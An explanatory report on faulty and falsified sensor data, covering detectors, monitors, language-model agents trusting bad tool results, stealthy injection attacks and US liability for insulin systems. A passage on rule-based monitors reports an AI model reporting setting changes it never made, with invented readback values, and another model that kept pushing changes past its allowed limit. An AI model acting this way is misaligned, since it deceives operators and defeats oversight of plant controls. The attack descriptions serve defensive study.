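The simulated gaps need to resemble real failures. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) trained several models on the same simulated faults. One standard neural network's macro-F1 score (out of 100) fell by about 2 points when the gaps were scattered or brief, but by 5.6 to 8.3 points when a whole axis, type of measurement or device was missing. The best model also used a mask marking the missing values, so it had some of the explicit fault information that ordinary classifiers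 lack.

Another option is to train a separate model for each sensor and combine their probabilities. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) did this for wearable sensors, and macro-F1 fell by less than 0.9 points when any one device failed. But the system weights all sensors equally, can't adapt if several fail, and has no method yet for handling calibration drift.

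A missing sensor is easy to simulate and recognise, but a drifting or stuck one sends values that look normal. A model trained only with missing inputs does not learn to discount these values.

### Detectors for unusual inputs

A separate detector can check whether the readings resemble the training data before the model uses them. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the innovation test to several readings at once:

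$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the set of readings, $\mu$ is their averages in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The designer sets a limit using fault-free data, and the system withholds the model's answer when $d^2$ exceeds that limit.

Suppose two thermometers on a pipe both average 80 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and their readings have a correlation of 0.98. Readings of 75 and 90 °C are each ordinary, but together their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is $d^2 = 56$, above the 1% limit of 9.2, so the detector rejects them. If both thermometers drift and wrongly read 90 °C, $d^2$ is 1 and the detector accepts the readings. The detector can also reject correct readings, for example when a real leak cools one end of the pipe in a way that never occurred in the training data.

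The camera-fault models by Roy and colleagues are another example of a separate detector.

A detector can also check the model's output. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for a model that uses sensor data to estimate how many operating cycles a machine has left. That number can't increase, and it can fall by at most one for each cycle the machine runs. The detector takes the last few estimates it accepted, carries each forward to the present and compares their median with the new estimate. If the difference is too large, the detector refers the decision to a person.

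Suppose the estimate of remaining life was 25 cycles five cycles ago and is now 90. It should now be about 20, so comparing it with earlier estimates catches the error, while checking only that it lies between 0 and 150 would miss it. An estimate that is too high could delay urgent maintenance.

The false-alarm rate in this system depends on how the designer sets the limit. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, and when the program rejects one estimate, it has to judge the next against an older history. In one test, the researchers ignored these effects and got 14% false alarms instead of the 5% they aimed for. When they calibrated the limit on whole machine histories, the program referred 2.7% of healthy windows to a person.

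The detection tests used deliberate manipulation, so they don't show how many ordinary sensor faults the program would find. The program misses any error smaller than the allowed difference, and it would probably also miss a bias present from the start, because the earlier estimates would share it.

### Rule-based monitors

A rule-based monitor limits what a mistaken model can do, whatever caused the mistake. The model proposes a command, and a separate program checks it against fixed limits, such as a maximum valve opening or a maximum change per hour, then passes it on, reduces it or rejects it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for language models that plan how a plant should recover from a fault. Either rules or a simulation would check each proposal before it reaches the equipment.

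*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes language models that changed settings on a live industrial plant through such a safety layer. The models brought the controlled quantity, such as temperature, into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. In another test run, the model kept submitting changes after using up the total change it was allowed, so the run ended after five refusals in a row.

The safety layer controlled the plant's settings but not what the models reported about them. In one run, GLM-5.2 issued no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes of setting, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice the data showed that the setting hadn't changed, and the model attributed this to the plant. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the data it had at the time, compared with 4% to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

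A monitor also can't prevent mistakes caused by false readings if it uses those readings itself. *GridAnchor* (2026) criticizes safety filters that adjust a learned controller's actions for using the state they receive without checking it. For example, if the tank transmitter is stuck at 60%, a rule against filling above 80% never takes effect, so the tank still needs its separate float switch.

### Do language-model agents notice false results?

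A language-model agent calls software tools and decides what to do based on the results. A tool could return a sensor reading, but most experiments have used web searches, databases or calculations. A limited search found no test of agents on ordinary faults in physical sensors, so applying those experiments' findings to sensors is an inference. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) came close by testing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano on simulated heating and ventilation faults, but it left for future work the problem of telling sensor drift from a real fault.

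In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents carried out multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or controlling a vehicle, and in most trials one tool failed once. The failure was either an explicit error or a plausible wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported one in 26.8% of trials in which the tool worked correctly, so the 58.8% overstates how well they recognised false values. Versions designed to reason at length noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. These results suggest that an agent is more likely to notice a disconnected sensor than one that reads 30% too high.

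Language-model agents often accept even large errors from a tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models and altered the numbers that a calculation tool returned. Agents used the wrong number in their final answer 35.5% of the time when it was off by up to a factor of two, and 24.5% of the time when it was off by more. Without the tool, the same models solved 85% of the problems correctly. An agent usually can't work out for itself what a sensor should read, so it might accept false sensor readings more often.

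Other experiments found that agents often act on false data. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), agents completed 92% to 99% of data-analysis tasks when tool results were correct, and corrupted results lowered that rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with faults ended in a confident, made-up answer. This happened when the agent accepted the faulty data on first receiving it.

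Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. In Kraishan's study, an instruction to check every result made no clear difference for the two models tested. In Yang and colleagues' study, instructions to verify results reduced the use of false ones, and labelling a web search as unreliable also helped somewhat. A quality flag on a sensor reading might have a similar effect. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends labelling network measurements with their origin, coverage and uncertainty before an agent uses them.

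### Old readings and contradictory sources

Agents are also poor at judging when a result is too old. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) showed people conversations and asked whether the agent should call a tool again or rely on an earlier result. The conversations covered 76 scenarios, from published specifications that hardly change to fast-moving stock prices. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65% at matching people's choices, where random guessing would score 50%.

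A reading can also go out of date while the model computes its answer. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a case in which a language model controlled heaters. The heaters stayed on while the model computed its next command, so the equipment was no longer in the state that the command was based on. An ordinary program could reject readings older than a set limit more reliably than the model, since it only has to compare two times.

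Language models can ignore correct sensor data when a person contradicts it. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four models motion data from a wearable device along with a false claim by the user, such as that they were sitting when they were walking. The models followed the user's claim in 88.8% to 100% of cases involving physical activity. The problem was smaller when the sensor data came in a form with a clearer meaning than raw numbers.

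The researchers changed the models' internal calculations to give the user's claim less influence. Accuracy on these tasks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21.9% and 27.5%, which is about what random guessing among the four possible answers would achieve.

### Withholding suspect results

The program that runs an agent's tools can check the results itself. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested this on database searches that ignored part of a request. Suppose an agent asks how many human liver samples a database holds, and the database ignores the word "liver". It returns 150, the number of all human samples. The checking program proceeds as follows:

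1. It asks for the number of human samples that are not from the liver, and for the number of all human samples.
2. It adds the liver and non-liver counts, which should equal the total. If the database ignores the tissue in both requests, the sum is 300 instead of 150.
3. It repeats the original request once, in case the fault was temporary.
4. If the check fails again, it withholds the number from the agent, which can try another tool or answer that the count can't be determined.

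The researchers compared this with weaker responses to a failed check, using seven models:

| Response to a failed check | Average share of wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

The warning alone did little to reduce wrong answers, although the agents became less confident and often mentioned it. Withholding the number reduced wrong answers for every model, including three newer ones, for which they fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. The program did this mostly by giving no answer, not by finding the right one. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, it answered 67% of the tasks overall, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

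Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could do a similar check by comparing a tank's level with its filling data. This check would miss faults that keep the readings consistent with each other, such as a unit error that made the level and the flows in and out all 20% too high.

Withholding a reading is also easier for an agent that answers questions than for one that controls equipment. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) argues that an agent needs both a way to detect bad feedback and a reliable alternative once it rejects that feedback. An agent that controls a filling valve could close it and call an operator, but would have to do so before the tank ran dry.

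## Readings falsified on purpose

A person who falsifies readings can choose the moment, size and direction of the error and adapt to the system's tests, whereas an ordinary sensor fault doesn't depend on what the receiving system is about to do. Suppose a reactor overheats once a year and its temperature sensor is broken 1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the sensor misses an overheating about once a century. An attacker who controls the sensor can wait for an overheating and hide it, or cause one by making the reactor look too cold.

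Many methods for handling faults don't work well against attackers. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, point out that these methods usually assume a manageable list of failure modes, errors of limited size or errors that follow a known probability distribution. An attacker can violate any of these assumptions. An attacker who knows the system's fault model can also send false readings that, under that model, a healthy sensor is as likely to send as a faulty one, so Bayes' rule never raises the estimated probability of a fault.

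Fawzi and colleagues cite an attack on an industrial control system in Queensland, Australia, in January 2000. The attacker got into controllers that operated sewage valves, and a million litres of sewage flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. That attacker took over the controllers directly, but false readings could have a similar effect if a controller opened valves in response to them.

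### What authentication and time stamps can stop

Authentication proves which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. One common method is a message authentication code, which the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ.

A replayed message passes this check. If an oximeter sends a reading of 97% at 14:00, an attacker can record the message and send it again at 14:20 with its valid code. To prevent this, the sender has to include the time in the message before calculating the code, and the receiver has to reject old messages.

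| Falsification | Does authentication stop it? | Does an authenticated time stamp stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another device poses as the sensor | Yes, if the key is secret | Not needed |
| Someone alters a message on the way | Yes, if the key is secret | Not needed |
| Someone replays or delays a genuine message | No | Yes, once the message is older than the limit |
| Someone takes over the genuine sensor | No | No |
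| Someone interferes with the quantity at the sensor | No | No |

A valid code or signature proves where a reading came from, but not that it is true. A compromised sensor can sign false readings with its own key and timestamp them correctly. A thermometer that somebody has warmed may work perfectly and still report the wrong temperature for the room. In *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jovanov and Pajic (2017) mention attacks on satellite navigation as an example of interference with a sensor's surroundings.

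Authentication also can't prevent someone from blocking messages. An opioid pump that runs only on permission that expires after a set time will stop when messages are blocked, but a system that can't stop safely still needs another source of data.

### False vital signs and the opioid interlock

In *Understanding the Security of Interoperable Medical Devices using Attack Graphs*, Taylor, Venkatasubramanian and Shue analysed how an attacker could defeat an opioid interlock. Their system connects a pump, a pulse oximeter and a capnograph, which measures exhaled carbon dioxide, to a coordinator they assume is trustworthy. An attack graph starts from a harmful outcome, here an overdose, and works back to the events that could cause it. The causes they found were wrong settings, false information from the patient's health record, and device data that are missing, false or late.

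An attacker can prevent a needed stop just by sending vital signs that look normal while the patient's breathing slows. The coordinator then has no reason to stop the pump and may allow further doses. Late readings can have the same effect if the coordinator treats them as current.

Timed permission does not solve this problem, because false normal readings would keep the permits coming.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to falsify the data from both monitors and the pump at once, because otherwise an alarm may sound. Whether this is true depends on the coordinator's rule for stopping the pump. The third version of King and colleagues' program stops the pump only if both monitors show values out of range, so one false normal reading would be enough to keep it running. If either monitor can stop the pump, the attacker has to falsify readings from both to prevent a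 stop, but from only one to cause an unnecessary stop.

Taylor and colleagues leave needless pump stops out of their analysis because a patient in pain can call for help. They note that both too much and too little insulin can be dangerous, which roughly doubles the number of attacks to consider. Even for opioids, ignoring needless stops probably understates the risk, because staff may turn the interlock off if false readings keep stopping the pump.

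Attackers can use largely the same routes whether the coordinator or a caregiver controls the pump, since false readings can mislead both. But a caregiver at the bedside can also look at the patient.

Taylor and colleagues recommend using cryptography to secure the connections, and barcode scanners and drug libraries to catch wrong settings. They identify possible attacks but don't estimate how likely they are. If the devices themselves are compromised, the remaining defence is redundant sensors, at least some of which the attacker has not reached.

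### How much damage an undetected attack can do

An innovation test has to accept the ordinary errors of a healthy sensor, so it also accepts small falsifications. A stricter limit causes many more false alarms. If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are normally distributed, halving the largest innovation it accepts raises the rate to about 20%.

An attacker who knows the limit can keep every innovation just below it. The total damage then depends on how quickly old errors fade. Let $e_t$ be the error in the system's estimate, $a$ the fraction of it that remains after one step, $K$ the fraction of each innovation that the filter adds to its estimate, and $z_t$ the innovation. Ignoring noise,

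$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + K z_{t+1}$$

If the test accepts innovations up to $L$ and $a$ is between 0 and 1, an attack that starts from a correct estimate can never push the error above

$$\frac{K L}{1-a}$$

Suppose a heated vessel naturally loses 10% of any temperature difference each minute, so $a = 0.9$. With one reading a minute, $K = 0.5$ and $L = 2$ °C, an undetected attacker can cause an error of at most 10 °C. An attack can still pass the test, but the designer can use this limit to work out how large a safety margin the vessel needs.

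The error has no such bound for a storage tank whose level stays where it is, because $a = 1$. With the same $K$ and a limit of two percentage points, the attacker can add one point of error with every reading, or 60 points in an hour. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) discusses attacks of this kind, in which the error grows without limit while the innovations stay small.

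Some researchers design detectors to limit the damage from attacks the detectors miss. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) takes this approach because no detector of the type it studies can catch every subtle attack. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calculates a region that contains every estimation error an undetected attacker could cause, then looks for the design that makes this region smallest.

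Jovanov and Pajic show that authenticating only some of the messages can restore a limit on the estimation error an attacker can cause. This is useful on networks with little room for authentication codes, such as the basic version of CAN, which is used in cars and carries at most 64 bits of data per message.

In the tank example, suppose every tenth message is authentic. If the estimate is wrong by more than two points when that message arrives, the innovation exceeds the limit and the system raises an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to undo most of the error before each authentic message, even if they know when it will come. If we ignore noise, the error cannot exceed six points.

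In three automotive case studies, Jovanov and Pajic found that authenticating less than 10% of messages was enough for satisfactory control. They assume that the attacker can alter messages but doesn't have the authentication key, so their method would not help against a compromised sensor that signs its own false readings. An occasional fingerstick test could similarly limit the error from a compromised glucose sensor, because the test doesn't use that sensor.

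### Recovering the true state despite false readings

With enough sensors, a receiving system can sometimes calculate the true state even when an attacker controls some of them. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its sensor readings over time. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that the state can be recovered with up to $s$ corrupted sensors if and only if the system remains observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed.

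Suppose liquid flows into a tank at an unknown constant rate, and the receiving system must determine both the level and the flow. One working level gauge is enough, because the system can calculate the flow from how fast the level rises. It couldn't determine the level from a flow meter alone, because the meter doesn't measure how full the tank was at the start.

Suppose the system has two level gauges and a flow meter, and an attacker controls one of the three. One gauge reads 50% and the other 70%, both rise by one point a minute, and the flow meter's reading matches that rise. The true level could be 50%, with the second gauge falsified, or 70%, with the first falsified. The readings are identical in both cases, so the system can detect that something is wrong but can't determine the true level.

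The system fails the test because removing both gauges leaves only the flow meter. Replacing the flow meter with a third level gauge solves this, because any two sensors can then be removed and the remaining gauge still determines both quantities.

The number is $2s$ because two competing explanations of the readings can each involve up to $s$ false sensors. Only the sensors that are correct under both explanations can rule one of them out, so those sensors must be enough to determine the state by themselves. When every sensor measures the same single quantity, the requirement is $2s+1$ sensors, the same as for the median. Recovery is never guaranteed if half or more of the sensors are corrupted.

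Checking the condition can take a lot of computing. With 20 sensors, three of which may be corrupted, there are 38,760 ways to remove six. The theorem also assumes that the system's model is exact, that the attacker always controls the same sensors and that the other sensors have no noise. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) likewise limits the guarantee of exact recovery to systems without noise. In a real plant, an attacker could probably hide small errors in the noise.

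### False messages between vehicles

Researchers have measured how well such attacks and defences work in connected cars. In collaborative perception, cars share data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested attacks by someone who controls one participating car and tries to add a false car to another car's view or remove a real one. Authentication doesn't stop this, because the attacker changes the data before the car signs it.

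The main tests used 300 simulated scenarios for adding a car and 300 for removing one:

| Data that the cars share | Success in adding a car | Success in removing a car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features calculated by a neural network | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Removing a car from shared lists is hard because any car that detects it and sends accurate data will still list it. The researchers used a lenient test for adding a car, counting any overlap between the false detection and the intended position as a success. They also replayed recordings from three real cars through Baidu's Apollo driving software. When they removed a moving car from the data, the software reported a collision.

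Their defence has each car share a map of which areas are free, occupied or unknown. A car detected in an area that another vehicle has marked as free is suspicious, as is an occupied area with no detected object. The study's summary gives a detection rate of 91.5% with under 3% false alarms, but its results for the individual attacks show detection rates of 81% to 84% and false-alarm rates of 2% to 6%.

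The defence works only if at least one honest car can see the area in question. In the simulations, the honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the targeted car. A majority vote among the cars would be weaker, because the attacker can send false data to one car and correct data to the others.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a later attack that mostly evades this defence. The attack shifts the apparent position of a real car by no more than half a metre in each frame. The false position overlaps the real one, so the maps show little conflict. But the errors add up when the receiving car predicts the other car's path, so it may brake for a lane change that isn't happening.

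The researchers also proposed a new defence, which compares the data that different cars send about the small area around each important object. The table shows the share of attacks that each defence detected:

| Attack and data | Shared maps | Comparison around each object |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a car, simulated | 81–84% | – |
| Shifting a car, simulated | 5–13% | 58–84% |
| Shifting a car, recorded with real vehicles | About 6% | 49–53% |

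Both defences had a false-alarm rate of 5% for the shifting attack, so the shared maps were sometimes no better than chance. Four other published defences did about as badly.

The new defence depends mainly on the attacker amplifying the false data to outweigh the honest cars' data. In single-frame tests without amplification, it detected only 9% to 15% of attacks, even though 42% to 68% of the attacks still moved the car close to the position the attacker intended. The researchers call the defence "not an assured cure".

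In a driving simulation, the attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and delayed necessary braking in 4 of 10 other cases. The new defence detected the attack in all 22 runs. These tests all used academic systems, and commercial ones may have unpublished defences.

If one case in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that finds 80% of attacks and has a 5% false-alarm rate would be right in fewer than 2% of its alarms, so braking hard at every alarm would cause the disruption an attacker wants. A car could instead ignore shared data about objects that its own sensors detect well enough. Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention this option but say that nobody has found a reliable way to do it without missing hidden objects, which are the reason for sharing data.

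## Liability in the United States

When a machine injures someone after acting on a false reading from another company's device, the injured person has to decide whom to sue and what to prove against each defendant. Most of the relevant US law is state law, so the answers vary by state. Novacheck, Burnett and Brinson (2019) explain in *Interoperability in Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* how this law applies to insulin systems that combine several companies' devices. They are lawyers at Bowman and Brooke, a firm that defends manufacturers, and they wrote the report for JDRF, a diabetes charity. They explain the law clearly, but their purpose is to help device makers avoid lawsuits and win them.

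### Three companies and one overdose

Suppose a patient is asleep with a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. The reading from company A's sensor jumps to 280 within five minutes and stays there. Company B's algorithm orders two extra units of insulin, and company C's pump delivers them. Each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the actual level falls to 40, and the patient has a seizure and is badly hurt.

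| Defendant | Likely claim | What the patient must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sensor) | Manufacturing defect | The reading was false because this sensor departed from its design | The sensor was within its stated accuracy |
| B (algorithm) | Design defect | A reasonable design would have limited or withheld the dose | A stricter design would also have withheld insulin that patients needed |
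| C (pump) | Manufacturing or design defect | The pump gave more than the algorithm ordered, or lacked a reasonable limit of its own | The pump delivered exactly what the algorithm ordered |
| Doctor or hospital | Negligence | A competent doctor or hospital would have chosen, set up or monitored the devices differently | They followed normal practice |

The patient must also show that the defect or negligence probably caused the injury. The defendants can reduce what they owe by proving that the patient was partly at fault, for example by ignoring an alarm.

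### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A manufacturing defect is an unintended departure from the product's design. If A's sensor left the factory with a damaged enzyme layer, the patient has to prove that the sensor was faulty but generally doesn't have to prove that A was careless. The US accuracy rule lets up to 1% of readings above 180 mg/dL be off by more than 40%, so a single false reading of 280 could have come from a sensor with no defect. Two hours of false readings would be much better evidence, and a laboratory test of the used sensor would be better still.

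A design defect affects every unit a company makes to that design. It can be hard to distinguish from a manufacturing defect. Novacheck and colleagues cite a Connecticut case in which the court treated the choice of a manufacturing process as possible evidence of a design defect.

A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to describe a risk. If A knew that a common drug made its sensor read too high and left this off the label, the patient could sue over the missing warning. According to Novacheck and colleagues, most product liability suits focus on warnings, because proving a design or manufacturing defect in a complex device usually takes expensive expert analysis.

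Warnings do little to prevent a false reading from causing an automatic overdose. B might tell users in its manual to confirm unexpected high readings with a fingerstick, but a sleeping patient can't do that. In some states, a warning doesn't excuse a company that could have used a safer design. In a Texas case about tyres fitted to rims of the wrong size, the court held that an adequate warning did not defeat the claim that the maker should have used a design that prevents such mismatches. By the same reasoning, a warning in B's manual would not by itself defeat a claim that B should have designed its algorithm more safely.

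### The component-supplier rule

Companies that sell parts have some protection when the finished product injures someone. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law from the American Law Institute, makes a component supplier liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and this caused the harm.

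The rule does not protect A if its sensor was faulty. It is more useful to A if the sensor was working properly and the false reading was one of the rare large errors described on its label, because the patient would then have to show that A took a substantial part in the integration.

Under the Restatement's comments, designing a component specifically for the finished product can count as substantial participation, and so can helping to modify the product to accept the component. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does technical advice by itself. A would probably keep its protection if it published its data format and error rates and left the rest to B. It could lose that protection if its engineers helped B decide how strongly the algorithm should respond to a sudden rise in the readings.

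The rule assumes that somebody designs the finished product, but in an open system, patients and their doctors choose the parts. B comes closest to designing the whole system, because its algorithm turns readings into doses. B could argue that it, too, sells only a part, but that argument would be weaker if B had tested its algorithm with A's sensor and C's pump and listed them as compatible.

Novacheck and colleagues suggest that manufacturers test their devices widely with other companies' products to fix problems before anyone is hurt. Testing alone probably isn't substantial participation, though later modifying a component to suit another company's product might be. A company that refused to test for fear of liability would make accidents more likely and would have trouble explaining the refusal to a jury.

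### Is a missing plausibility check a design defect?

B's algorithm accepted a rise of 160 mg/dL in five minutes, or 32 mg/dL per minute. Some researchers treat anything above about 2 mg/dL per minute as suspicious. The patient could argue that B should have withheld the extra insulin until a fingerstick confirmed the reading.

In many states, a patient who claims a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Some states also require that the alternative would not have greatly reduced the product's benefits or made it too expensive. A limit on sudden jumps should pass these tests, since it takes a few lines of code and would rarely interfere with correct readings. The patient's case would be stronger if a competitor already had such a check. Novacheck and colleagues warn that lawyers for injured patients can use newer, improved products as evidence that a safer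 design was available.

If no company had such a check when B sold its algorithm, B could argue that it had followed the state of the art. The effect of this defence varies between states. In Nebraska it can defeat the claim completely, while in Indiana it creates a presumption that the product was not defective, which the patient can try to rebut.

The patient's case would be much weaker if the sensor had drifted from 120 to 280 over several hours. A limit on sudden jumps would have accepted every reading, so the patient would need to propose a more sophisticated detector. Programs that detect compression lows are a discouraging comparison, since the two from the University of Padova found only just over half of the faults in real patients.

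An alternative design also has to be reasonable for all users, including those it would harm. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, a drift detector would prevent three overdoses a year but needlessly delay insulin 2,000 times. If an overdose is 50 times as bad as a delayed dose, the detector prevents harm equal to 150 delayed doses and causes 2,000 delays, so B was right to leave it out. If a better detector prevented the same overdoses with only 100 needless delays, B should have included it. A jury might find this comparison hard to accept, because it sees the injured patient but not the patients whose insulin the detector would have delayed. Novacheck and colleagues therefore advise companies to record why they rejected alternative designs. A calculation like this one, with real numbers, would be a good way to do that.

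B might also argue that its algorithm is not a product. Dinerstein notes in *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?* that courts have hesitated to apply product liability to software because it is intangible. If B won this argument, the patient would have to prove that B was negligent. The argument is probably stronger for a phone app than for an algorithm that comes installed on a pump, as in the Omnipod 5.

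### Fifty-one software-injury cases

Dinerstein summarises a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 51 cases in which software contributed to an injury and a human was involved in the decision. The cases came from inside and outside healthcare, and the reviewers found three main kinds of dispute:

- Patients sued developers over defects in software that manages care, and sued hospitals over how they had chosen, maintained or updated it.
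- Patients sued doctors for relying on a wrong recommendation from software.
- Patients sued doctors, hospitals and developers after software inside a medical device malfunctioned.

In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the patient's side argued that a badly designed screen in a drug-management program led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The court held that the claim was viable, which allowed the case to continue but did not establish that the software was defective.

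The disputes about software inside devices most resemble the accident with A, B and C. In those cases, patients struggled to identify a specific design defect because they could see little of how the device worked. The problem would be worse with a learned model, since even its designer may not be able to explain why it ordered a particular dose.

An automatic overdose at night differs from all 51 cases because nobody reviewed the dose. Dinerstein observes that software is rarely found at fault when a human has oversight. B would find it harder to shift blame to a doctor who never saw the reading.

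The review can't show how often software injures people or how often injured people win their cases. People with serious injuries are more likely to hire a lawyer, and many disputes probably settle without a ruling.

### The doctor, the hospital and the patient

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states have adopted, the maker of a prescription device only has to warn the prescribing doctor. The doctor then decides what to tell the patient. If the doctor already knew about a risk, the maker can argue that a better warning would have changed nothing.

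Some courts have made exceptions to the doctrine that could easily apply to insulin systems. New Jersey has one for products that companies advertise directly to consumers. Courts have refused to apply the doctrine to certain contraceptives because patients take an active part in choosing them. A California court rejected it for a cold-therapy device that patients operate at home. An Illinois court let a patient sue over incomplete operating instructions for a portable oxygen chamber, even though a doctor had prescribed it.

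People with diabetes often choose their own devices, use them at home and see advertisements for them. Novacheck and colleagues acknowledge that some users know at least as much about these systems as their doctors. They suggest that companies include instructions urging patients to choose and monitor their devices with a doctor, partly because this may persuade a court to keep the doctrine. But such instructions would help patients only if the doctor understood how the particular combination of devices behaves.

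A claim against the doctor depends on what a competent doctor would have done. The facts described in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, could raise this question. Katelyn Dickson alleges that she switched to the Dexcom G6 sensor on her doctor's advice while pregnant, although its user guide said not to use it during pregnancy. In October 2022, when she was pregnant again, she crashed her car at 65 miles per hour. She alleges that her glucose had dropped without the sensor warning her, and that emergency responders measured it at 53 mg/dL. She sued only Dexcom, which argued that she had misused the device.

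A hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself in choosing or maintaining equipment. A recall makes it clearer what a careful hospital should do. *Milijuni senzora za mjerenje šećera povučeni nakon smrti pacijenata*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list based on NBC News reporting, describes a US endocrinologist who had discharged a patient with an Abbott sensor. The doctor checked the serial number, found that the recall covered it, contacted the patient to arrange a replacement, and told the hospital to remove its remaining stock. A hospital that had received the same notice and done nothing would be much easier to sue.

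### Dividing the damages

Juries in almost all states can divide responsibility among several parties, including the patient. Suppose the patient's losses are $1 million, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to company A, 30% to company B and 10% to the patient for leaving an alarm switched off. If each company pays only its own share, A owes $600,000 and B owes $300,000. If A is bankrupt, the patient gets only B's $300,000.

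Under the older rule of joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full $900,000 from B, which would then have to try to recover A's share. Most states have limited or abolished this rule. Wisconsin, for example, no longer applies it to defendants with less than 51% of the fault. In some states, a patient who is mostly to blame may get nothing.

Companies that build a closed system together usually agree in advance who will pay if a patient sues. A promise to cover another company's losses is called an indemnity. Novacheck and colleagues point out that makers of fully open devices have no such contracts with each other. An insurer covering an algorithm also has to price the risk of sensors that its maker didn't choose and that may not exist yet.

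Fully open systems are still largely hypothetical, as FDA's listings tie each algorithm to particular sensors and pumps. The companies can therefore agree on indemnities before an accident. Such a contract mainly determines which company ultimately pays, and the patient still has to prove a defect.

### Higginbottom v. Dexcom and Tandem

In one lawsuit, the alleged accident was much like the one with A, B and C, except that the patient gave himself one of the doses. According to the complaint, which the court summarises in *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc.*, Anthony Higginbottom used a Dexcom G6 sensor with a Tandem insulin pump. He put on a new sensor on the evening of 4 August 2020, and it soon gave very high readings, including 258 mg/dL at 2:00 the next morning and 214 at 7:00. At about 7:28, when it read 218, he gave himself a correction dose.

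The complaint alleges that the pump kept adding insulin and gave another dose at 8:43, while he was driving near Cheyenne, Wyoming. His glucose dropped, he lost consciousness and hit a truck, and he died of his injuries. His father alleges that the readings were falsely high, that the pump gave too much insulin on top of the correction, and that neither device sounded an alarm.

These facts have at least two possible explanations. If the true glucose level was normal, the correction dose was itself an overdose, and the sensor was probably the main cause. If the level really was 218, the correction may have been reasonable, and the extra insulin would be the problem. The summary of the complaint mentions no blood measurement from that morning that could settle this. The same uncertainty would arise in many accidents involving several devices, giving each company a reason to blame the other.

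The case is also unusual because it names a pump maker. Of 44 suits over the G6 that users or their families originally filed in the California state court, 43 named only Dexcom. Courts have therefore had little opportunity to decide how to divide fault between sensor makers and pump makers.

### Event logs as evidence

Novacheck and colleagues recommend that each device keep a secure log of its messages, user inputs, operations and condition. In the accident with A, B and C, the logs could show that A's sensor sent 280, that B's algorithm received 280 and ordered two units, and that C's pump delivered two units. This would probably clear C. The logs would also show whether an alarm sounded and whether anyone responded to it. The devices' clocks would have to agree.

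The patient could not use the logs to show that their true glucose was 120, because a false reading of 280 looks the same in a log as a correct one. To show that, the patient needs a fingerstick result or a blood sample from around the time of the accident. Anyone who suspects a false reading should therefore measure the patient's glucose with a meter as soon as possible and keep the sensor for testing.

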